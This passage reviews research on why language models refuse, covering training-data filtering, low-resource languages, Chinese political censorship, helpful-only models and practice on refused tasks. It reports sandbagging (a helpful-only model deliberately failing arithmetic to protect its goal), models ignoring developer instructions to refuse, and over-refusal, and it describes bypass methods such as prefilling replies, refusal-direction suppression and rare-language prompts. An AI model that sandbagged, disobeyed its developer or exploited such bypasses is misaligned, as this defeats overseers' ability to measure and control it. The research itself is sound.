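It is hard to know exactly what a model trained on a real corpus has seen, so Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, invented a small world of drugs and their effects. Some effects are harmless, such as lower blood pressure, and some are dangerous, such as heart failure. A model is allowed to say what a drug does, even if the effect is dangerous, because a user might be asking about side effects. But it must refuse to name a drug that causes a given dangerous effect.

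They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world's text. One version contained everything. Another left out the forbidden statements, which go from a dangerous effect to a drug, but kept those that go from a drug to its effect. A third left out every mention of a dangerous effect. After fine-tuning, all the models could refuse direct requests for forbidden information, so in this simple world coverage made no visible difference to whether the models could learn a basic refusal.

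What the training data left out made a large difference to how much dangerous knowledge remained behind the refusals. The model that had never seen a forbidden statement could still work out many of them by reversing the permitted ones. When the researchers wrote the start of its reply, the attack succeeded 31 percent of the time, and after further training on a harmless task the figure was 43 percent. Both figures were close to zero for the model that had seen no dangerous effects at all, but its accuracy on safe questions was 54 percent, compared with 73 percent for the model that had seen everything.

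Two models could therefore refuse the same direct request although only one of them was able to answer it.

### Which refused topics these results apply to

The toxicity experiments covered hate speech and harassment, so their results apply most directly to those topics. For them, more coverage seems to make a model easier to control, up to a point. The same is probably true of burglary, blackmail and fraud, although nobody has run the experiment. "How do I get into a house without a key?" contains only common words, and no realistic filter would make them unfamiliar. A model has to learn from context whether the person asking is a burglar or has been locked out.

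Nerve agents and dangerous viruses are more like medicine, since they have a specialised vocabulary that a filter could largely remove. Thin coverage might therefore make refusals easier to teach. But Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine and taught their models to refuse all of it, whereas a developer worried about biological weapons wants the model to explain vaccines. Harmless and dangerous biology share most of their vocabulary, so the model would have to make the kind of distinction that token filtering seemed to impair. Companies that filter whole documents should also be careful about relying on the result for medicine, because it came from removing individual tokens.

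Some dangers can be described in ordinary words. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined a request about bleach and ammonia whose wording would be familiar even to a model that had lost its knowledge of chemistry.

Computer security falls between these cases. It has its own technical terms, but attackers and defenders use the same ones, and either can use a program that scans a network for weaknesses. Removing the whole subject from the training data might make a blanket refusal easy to teach, but a model would need more knowledge of the subject to learn to help an administrator test her own network and refuse to help an intruder.

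All of these experiments used small models, of at most 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. The subject's vocabulary would then be more familiar to the model, so any benefit for refusal training might shrink too.

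## Two natural tests: languages with little data and politically censored subjects

The filtering experiments used small models trained for the purpose. Two natural tests allow similar comparisons in models that people use. Training corpora contain far less text in some languages than in others, so researchers can give a model the same request in a language that is common in its training data and in one that is rare there. Chinese regulation also makes developers restrict political subjects that people elsewhere write about freely, so researchers can compare models whose developers face different rules.

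### Refusals become less common in rarer languages

If models refuse whatever is unfamiliar, they should refuse more often in Hausa than in French. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated harmful requests into nine languages with plenty of text and nine with little, then gave the translations to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant replies, which were nonsense or missed the instruction.

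They report two rates for each language. *F* is the share of all replies that were relevant, and *H* is the share of relevant replies that were harmful. The share of requests refused is therefore

*F* × (1 − *H*).

In Hausa, *F* was 0.76 and *H* was 0.32, which gives 0.76 × 0.68, or about 52 percent. The table applies the same calculation to the other languages.

| | Refused | Harmful answer | Irrelevant reply |
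|---|---|---|---|
| Nine languages with plenty of text (average) | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| Nine languages with little text (average) | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Armenian | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Hausa | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Kamba | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| Igbo | 45% | 27% | 28% |

Scarce text made GPT-4 worse in languages with little data. It produced more nonsense and more harmful answers, and it refused about half as often. Errors in the machine translation probably caused some of the nonsense.

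More recent open models behave similarly. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl and tested one chat model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages that make up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, 78.9 percent in languages that make up between 0.1 and 1 percent, and only 43.9 percent in languages with a smaller share, such as Khmer and Yoruba. In this last group, Gemma refused 70.3 percent, Llama 32.5 percent and Qwen 28.8 percent.

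Harmless requests are a better test of whether unfamiliarity alone makes a model refuse, because safety training gives the model no reason to decline them. In the rarest languages, the three models refused 9.8 percent of harmless requests, and the judge Aziz and colleagues used tended to overcount refusals. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, did find a small effect in the direction the scarcity explanation predicts. GPT-4o declined no questions in English, 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2 percent in Zulu. The three newer models tested declined less than 0.1 percent overall.

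### Pretraining or post-training

Shen and colleagues tested Llama 2 before and after safety training to find where the gap came from. In the base model, 77.4 percent of relevant replies were harmful in five well-covered languages, and 80.4 percent in five rare ones. In Meta's finished chat model, the figures were 35.6 and 57.0 percent. The gap therefore arose almost entirely during post-training.

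The team tested whether the gap between languages arose because Meta's safety examples were mostly in English and other common languages. They fine-tuned the base model on safety data they had translated into all the languages, in equal amounts. The harmful share fell to 57.4 percent in the well-covered languages but only to 70.6 percent in the rare ones. They concluded that the root cause is in pretraining, because a model that has read little of a language can't learn much from safety examples written in it.

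Their attempt to confirm this was less convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 that had done extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful share fell by 2.4 points in the rare languages, but by the same amount in the well-covered ones.

If Shen and colleagues are right about pretraining, having little text in a language makes refusal harder to teach, which is the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity caused refusals. If the problem is instead too few safety examples in rare languages, refusals depend on those examples rather than on how much other text is in the training data.

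The size of the gap varies between tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human annotators, found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. But *LSR* (2026) found that refusals fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages.

### One refusal direction for many languages

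Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that chat models mostly use one refusal mechanism across languages rather than a separate one for each. Using only English prompts, they calculated the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing it removed most refusals in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well.

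Yoruba was different even before any intervention. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of harmful requests in English and 82.9 percent in Yoruba, and Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4 and 56.6 percent. Strengthening the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only to 28 percent in Yoruba.

Factors other than the amount of text also affect compliance. Llama complied with 25 percent of requests in Japanese, 10 percent in Thai and 6 percent in Arabic, although Japanese has a larger share of Common Crawl than either of the other two. Perhaps Llama had less safety training in Japanese.

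Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with three more languages on Qwen 2.5 14B. The model complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. These figures count every reply that isn't a refusal, so many of the counted replies may be nonsense. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik.

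Ivanova also calculated a direction from each language and suppressed it. A model that already complies with 90 percent of requests has few refusals left to lose, so she measured the share of remaining refusals that disappeared:

Δ = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before),

where *c* is the rate of compliance. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no such effect even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that they can't reliably control refusals anywhere, which seems slightly too strong. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25 to 72 percent, so Δ was (0.72 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.63.

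Researchers disagree about why models fail to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training data. Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters in English but overlap more in other languages, and they blame the failures on this overlap. Aziz and colleagues think the model often does detect the harm. They calculated a harmfulness direction from languages with plenty of data and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85 percent chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But harmful requests in languages with little data scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models refuse. Strengthening the direction restored many of the refusals. On either account, having little training data in a language weakens the signal that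 leads to a refusal.

However, a model that has seen little Tajik text can still use some of the chemistry it learned from English when answering in Tajik. The language results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that models decline whatever looks unfamiliar, but weaker evidence against the idea that they decline subjects they know little about. Political censorship comes closer to testing the second idea, because text on the subject itself may be missing.

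### The maker of the model and the language of the question

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as incitement to subversion. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering such services to the public.

If a Chinese model declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests because its developers had little text about them, the language of the question should matter more than the maker of the model. Censors have removed much of that text from Chinese websites, but there is plenty in English, so the model should do much better when asked in English, and an American model should have trouble when asked in Chinese. If the refusals come from training that developers do to comply with the rules, the maker should matter more.

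*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) makes this comparison with 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, and asked most questions 100 times. The table shows results for questions in Chinese, taken from the paper's supplement and averaged over the settings they tried. An answer counts as completely inaccurate if it leaves out the key facts.

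| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0% | 7% |

The two Llama 2 models in the test had refusal rates of 1 and 3 percent. Models generally refused more in Chinese than in English, which suggests that missing text may have some effect. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

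Thirty of the questions were less sensitive, including ones about Xi Jinping, Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more cautious about politics in general. The supplement reports that BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements and least often on Chinese leaders and policies.

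The full list also includes obscure events that no model can have read much about, such as a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. GPT-3.5 refused none of the questions. However, Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal only if it was short and contained certain phrases, so they would have missed a long admission of ignorance. The phrases include both "I cannot" and "I do not know", so the refusal rates combine refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge.

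ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and is the only one from before the rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from an academic project, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't establish a cause. Scarcity is an especially poor explanation for another of their examples, DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

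### Changing only the place

Comparing models from different companies leaves many differences uncontrolled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided this by giving the same model different versions of each request. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in places such as Beijing and Shanghai, another in a foreign democracy, and a third in invented cities such as Kingsport and Fairhaven.

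Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China, and they refused the foreign and invented versions at about the same rate. Any large corpus contains a great deal about Beijing and nothing about politics in an invented city, so a model that refused for lack of text should have refused the invented version more often than the Chinese one.

The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censorship likewise targets collective action more than criticism. The models refused some mild criticism too. But when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the models could tell criticism from organising, so the refusals didn't come from an inability to distinguish the two.

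The same study's comparison between countries was much less clear. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used pairs of real events, one Chinese and one Western, such as the Tiananmen protests and the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. In 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese event but not the Western one. This criterion was easy to meet because the study tested many models, but a Gemini model answered all 64 questions.

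### The same pretraining with different refusals

The clearest case involves two models with the same pretraining, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the Llama model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed an automated search for subjects that a model refuses and ran it on both. Both refused many of the same subjects, including human trafficking, fraud and weapons. DeepSeek's model also refused every category of China-sensitive subject in the study, such as Taiwan, human rights and protests, while Llama answered in all of them.

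Both models learned from Meta's pretraining corpus, so it can't explain the difference. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model could still give detailed information about subjects it normally refused, including the events of 1989, which suggests that DeepSeek's fine-tuning did not damage what Llama knew about them.

They also tested a version that the AI company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove the censorship. At full precision, it answered questions in ten groups of sensitive subjects. A copy that stored the same parameters less precisely refused questions in all ten. Rounding a model's parameters doesn't remove any text from its training data, so these refusals must have a cause other than scarce data.

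Rager and colleagues point out that their search can't show whether a developer intended a refusal. DeepSeek trains its smaller models on text written by its largest one, so they may pick up its refusals too. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found that some models Japanese companies built from Chinese ones kept official Chinese positions. The company that made a model may therefore not have decided what it refuses.

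### What missing text may still explain

Chinese censorship affects training data as well as company policy. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little about protests in Chinese-language corpora, and China's rules also require developers to use lawful training data. A Chinese model might therefore have less information about a protest and also be trained not to discuss it.

A model may still learn the basic facts about a censored subject. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gave the true statement that China sent soldiers against protesters in 1989 a far higher probability than three false versions. But it gave false statements a higher probability than the true one that China now censors discussion of the massacre. The training data may have lacked text about the censorship, or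 the model's developers may have trained it to avoid the subject.

Missing training text may affect what models say more than whether they refuse. One of the Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model trained on little text about him could easily invent such an answer, but a model trained to avoid the truth might do so too. Missing text could be one reason DeepSeek and Ernie Bot gave many more completely inaccurate answers than the American models.

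Censored corpora also contain extra text from official sources. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media 3 to nearly 10 percent of the time. Their training data seems to include the official version of events, but the OpenAI models in Pan and Xu's test hardly ever refused.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured both effects in nine models that process images as well as text. All nine, including those from outside China, followed the Chinese state's framing more closely when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Refusals didn't follow this pattern and were slightly less common in Chinese overall. This suggests that the language of the training text affects a model's framing more than its willingness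 to answer.

A model can avoid a subject without refusing, which complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models shifted from refusing towards deflecting when the request was in Chinese. Counting only explicit refusals could therefore make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

Models from outside China also refuse political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, although their developers presumably trained them on plenty of Russian text. But the study also counted as refusals some replies in which a model said it did not know the person, and a lack of training data probably explains many of those.

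## What models lose by never practising the tasks they refuse

DeepSeek's version of Llama could still describe the events of 1989 that it normally refused to discuss. Describing events takes little practice, though, and models also refuse much longer and harder tasks. The practice claim is that post-training gives models little or no training signal on the tasks they refuse.

### Why refused tasks get no practice

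Developers collect demonstrations of the tasks they want a model to do. For a forbidden task, the demonstration is a refusal, and in preference training the refusal is the chosen response.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a forbidden request, seven refusals and one attempt. Each refusal gets a reward of 1 and the attempt gets 0. The average reward is 0.875, so relative to that average each refusal scores +0.125 and the attempt scores −0.875, however good or bad the attempt is. Training therefore makes attempts rarer without teaching the model what a good one looks like.

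On long tasks, lack of practice could matter a lot even if most of the steps are familiar. Take a refused task with 50 steps that fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Suppose that five of the steps occur only in this task, and that without practice the model gets each of those right 80 percent of the time. Its success rate falls to about 21 percent (0.99⁴⁵ × 0.8⁵). In real tasks, a mistake usually does less damage, because the model can notice it and try again.

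### What carries over from permitted tasks

The main argument against the practice claim is that few refused tasks rely entirely on unusual skills. A fraudulent appeal for money needs the same persuasive writing as an honest one, and work with dangerous chemicals uses chemistry taught in university courses.

A developer who considers astrology dishonest might train a model to refuse to write horoscopes, and include none in its post-training data. A newspaper horoscope needs twelve different entries of similar length, all friendly and addressed to the reader. The model would have practised this kind of writing on advice columns, greeting cards and product descriptions, and learned about the star signs in pretraining. If the developer removed the refusals, the model's first horoscopes would probably be quite good.

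A horoscope has to sound personal but be vague enough to fit anyone. Post-training mostly rewards clear and specific answers, so a model that has never practised horoscopes might predict a dental appointment on Thursday, or add a note that the stars don't affect anyone's finances. Some practice would help, but the model would need far less of it than if it had never practised writing at all.

There is some evidence of this kind of transfer. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, published in 2026, describes base models that researchers trained to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. The models also followed instructions on other topics, although some of them often refused harmful requests.

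Helpful-only models, which developers train to comply with all requests, provide another test. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, made one from Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary public data with the refusals removed. An automatic filter had already removed toxic conversations from much of this data, so the model can't have had much practice at harmful tasks. They report that it refused 72 percent less often than a model trained on the unedited data, with no loss of general ability.

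Ko and colleagues also gave their models 196 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was more helpful. The more helpful one was always the harmful one. The helpful-only model's accuracy was 29 percent higher than the best alternative's, although it had no training for this task. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the ordinary assistant may have been able to tell which response was more helpful but avoided choosing a harmful one.

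Anthropic relies on the overlap between permitted and refused tasks when it tests its models. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, it describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

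The task was entirely defensive, and the teams used the final model, not a helpful-only version. Even so, Anthropic considers the result the strongest single sign that the model might substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, though it concluded that the model did not reach that level overall. If Anthropic is right about the exercise, models can acquire much of the relevant skill from permitted biology. The result was less striking when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better this time, though the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others.

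### Testing models without their refusals

Developers test for dangerous abilities with helpful-only models because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for expert testing and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final model for tests that don't provoke refusals.

Anthropic did not directly compare the scores of the helpful-only and final versions, but it expects their abilities in risky areas to be broadly similar. A direct comparison wouldn't settle the claim about practice, because the final model would score close to zero on anything it refused. A better test is to compare a helpful-only model with a copy that has practised the task. However, helpful-only training can include examples of compliance with harmful requests, so the helpful-only model may already have had a little practice.

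Removing refusals sometimes reveals little ability. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on a test in which Claude Opus 5 had to run a harmful influence campaign. The final model refused, and the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. Lack of practice could explain this, but the task may simply be hard. Asking the helpful-only version to run a long publicity campaign for a charity would help show which explanation is right.

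Helpful-only models can also be worse than the assistants they stand in for. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that experts testing Mythos 5.1 had found its plans too optimistic and its estimates unreliable. The experts used a helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that these faults were somewhat worse in it than in the final model, which also had them.

The 2026 study of helpful-only fine-tuning found more problems of this kind. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and when it did comply, it often expressed regret when questioned afterward. Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when the developer instructed them to refuse, though they could follow other instructions. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly at simple arithmetic more often than the ordinary version did when a high score would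 obstruct its goal.

The researchers trained their own models to comply with harmful requests and found many of the same faults in them. Also teaching these models a consistent helpful-only character could reduce most of the faults, but one version of this training made the models deliberately underperform more often. A helpful-only model therefore differs from the original assistant in more than its refusals, so its low score on a task doesn't prove that the assistant lacks the skill.

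Models lose some of their skill when their refusals are overcome, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less. The average loss was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

### What extra practice added

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of what practice adds. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers further trained copies of it in biology and computer security to estimate how dangerous the model could become.

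The released model scored about zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the further training, it scored higher than human experts, who score roughly 20 percent. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing, and some to greater skill in biology. If lack of practice had been the main obstacle, the added practice should have produced most of the gain.

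The model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. This was its clearest weakness, although the task is harmless and the model rarely refused it. Its developers had no reason to keep the model from practising this task, though they may not have given it much practice.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have held gpt-oss back much compared with similar models. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the model's pretraining. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made this cut.

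In computer security, the released model never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. After the researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Other methods of improving its performance added at most four percentage points. Most of its failures had little to do with security in particular. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches.

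These failures suggest that security tasks rely heavily on general skills, which a model can practise on ordinary programming. But the failures are not good evidence about refused tasks, because this model did not refuse the work. A few hundred challenges may also be too few to teach much to a model that already has a lot of general training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even after this training the model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training dataset was fairly small and that they may have underestimated what the model could do. They suggest that more pretraining text might make the model more capable, because many harmful tasks depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning.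 If so, lack of knowledge would limit the model more than lack of practice.

### Why models play villains badly

Playing a villain is a useful test because models usually agree to do it, so we can observe how well they perform. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models scenes from a large collection of fiction and asked them to play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Language models then scored each reply, deducting points for anything out of character. The table shows the average scores and how common each kind of character was in the collection.

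| Character | Share of characters in the collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because models did especially badly with villains who were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish. Most of the drop in performance comes between flawed heroes and egoists, and egoists are more common in the collection than paragons. If the collection is at all typical of the fiction in pretraining corpora, a shortage of examples can't explain that drop. Scarcity could still contribute to the poor results with villains, who are rare in the collection.

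An assistant might make a poor egoist because post-training gives it constant practice at being considerate and honest, and probably very little at being selfish. It is also trained not to deceive people, which would have the same effect, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

Some of the results don't fit the safety explanation well. Characters described as loyal lost more points than those described as manipulative at every moral level where both appeared, and no developer trains models to avoid loyalty. In a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and physical threats instead of trying to outwit each other. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than aggression. It may also be harder to write a convincing schemer than an angry one.

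Yi and colleagues didn't test a base model or a helpful-only version of the same assistant, which would have helped identify the cause. If the base model played egoists well and the assistant didn't, post-training would be the likely cause. If the helpful-only version also played them well, the training against harmful behaviour would be a better explanation than lack of practice.

### What a low score can mean

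A model can score badly on a task because it lacks the knowledge, because it lacks practice, or because it is declining in a way that looks like a poor answer. Before trying to tell these apart, an evaluator has to separate out the open refusals. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, then

score = (1 − *r*) × *q*,

where *r* is the share of items the model refuses and *q* is its score on the rest.

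*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, shows how much scores can depend on whether refusals count as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2 percent of the items and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 40.9 percent. They scored 36.8 and 36.6 percent on the items they answered. If refusals count as failures, they score about 7 and 22 percent, which makes Fable 5.1 look about three times as good even though the two did almost equally well on what they answered. The comparison isn't perfect, because the items Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder than average.

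Nearly all of these refusals came with a notice about restrictions on harmful cybersecurity content. Fable 5 has separate classifiers that block such requests, so many of the refusals may not come from the model's training.

To look for hidden refusals in its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic had another model read 2,440 transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and researchers then read the nine most suspicious. In two, the helpful-only model had decided not to try very hard at part of a task. In six, it had considered refusing but then made a proper effort, and in the last it had only avoided an unfair shortcut. Anthropic concluded that such behaviour was unlikely to have affected its results much. But the check depends mostly on the model writing down its reasons, so it could miss a model that held back without saying so.

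Some low scores have more ordinary causes. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long biology task, compared with 0.81 for an earlier model. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earned points.

To distinguish the three main explanations, an evaluator would have to change one thing at a time and see whether the score changes.

| Change | If knowledge is missing | If practice is missing | If the model is holding back |
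|---|---|---|---|
| Give it the relevant documents | Score rises | Little change | Little change |
| Train it on similar tasks without adding facts | Little change | Score rises | Score may rise |
| Use a good helpful-only version | Little change | Little change | Score rises |
| Set a harmless task that needs the same facts and skills | Score stays low | Score stays low | Score is normal |

EleutherAI's filtered models are an example of the first row, since they did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant abstract to read. To test for the second row, an evaluator needs a comparison copy of the model with the same amount of training on something unrelated. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether practice at this task made the difference. Training on a refused task also teaches a model that it may do the task, so a higher score could mean that it has stopped withholding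 ability it already had.

The method in the last row avoids the problems with helpful-only models, but it is hard to find a harmless task that closely matches the refused one. Liu and colleagues could match political requests by changing only the place names. In biology or computer security, a harmless task may differ from the dangerous one in exactly the steps that the model has never practised.

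Outside researchers can make all four changes to an open model. For the strongest closed models, they usually depend on the developer for a helpful-only version and the further training.
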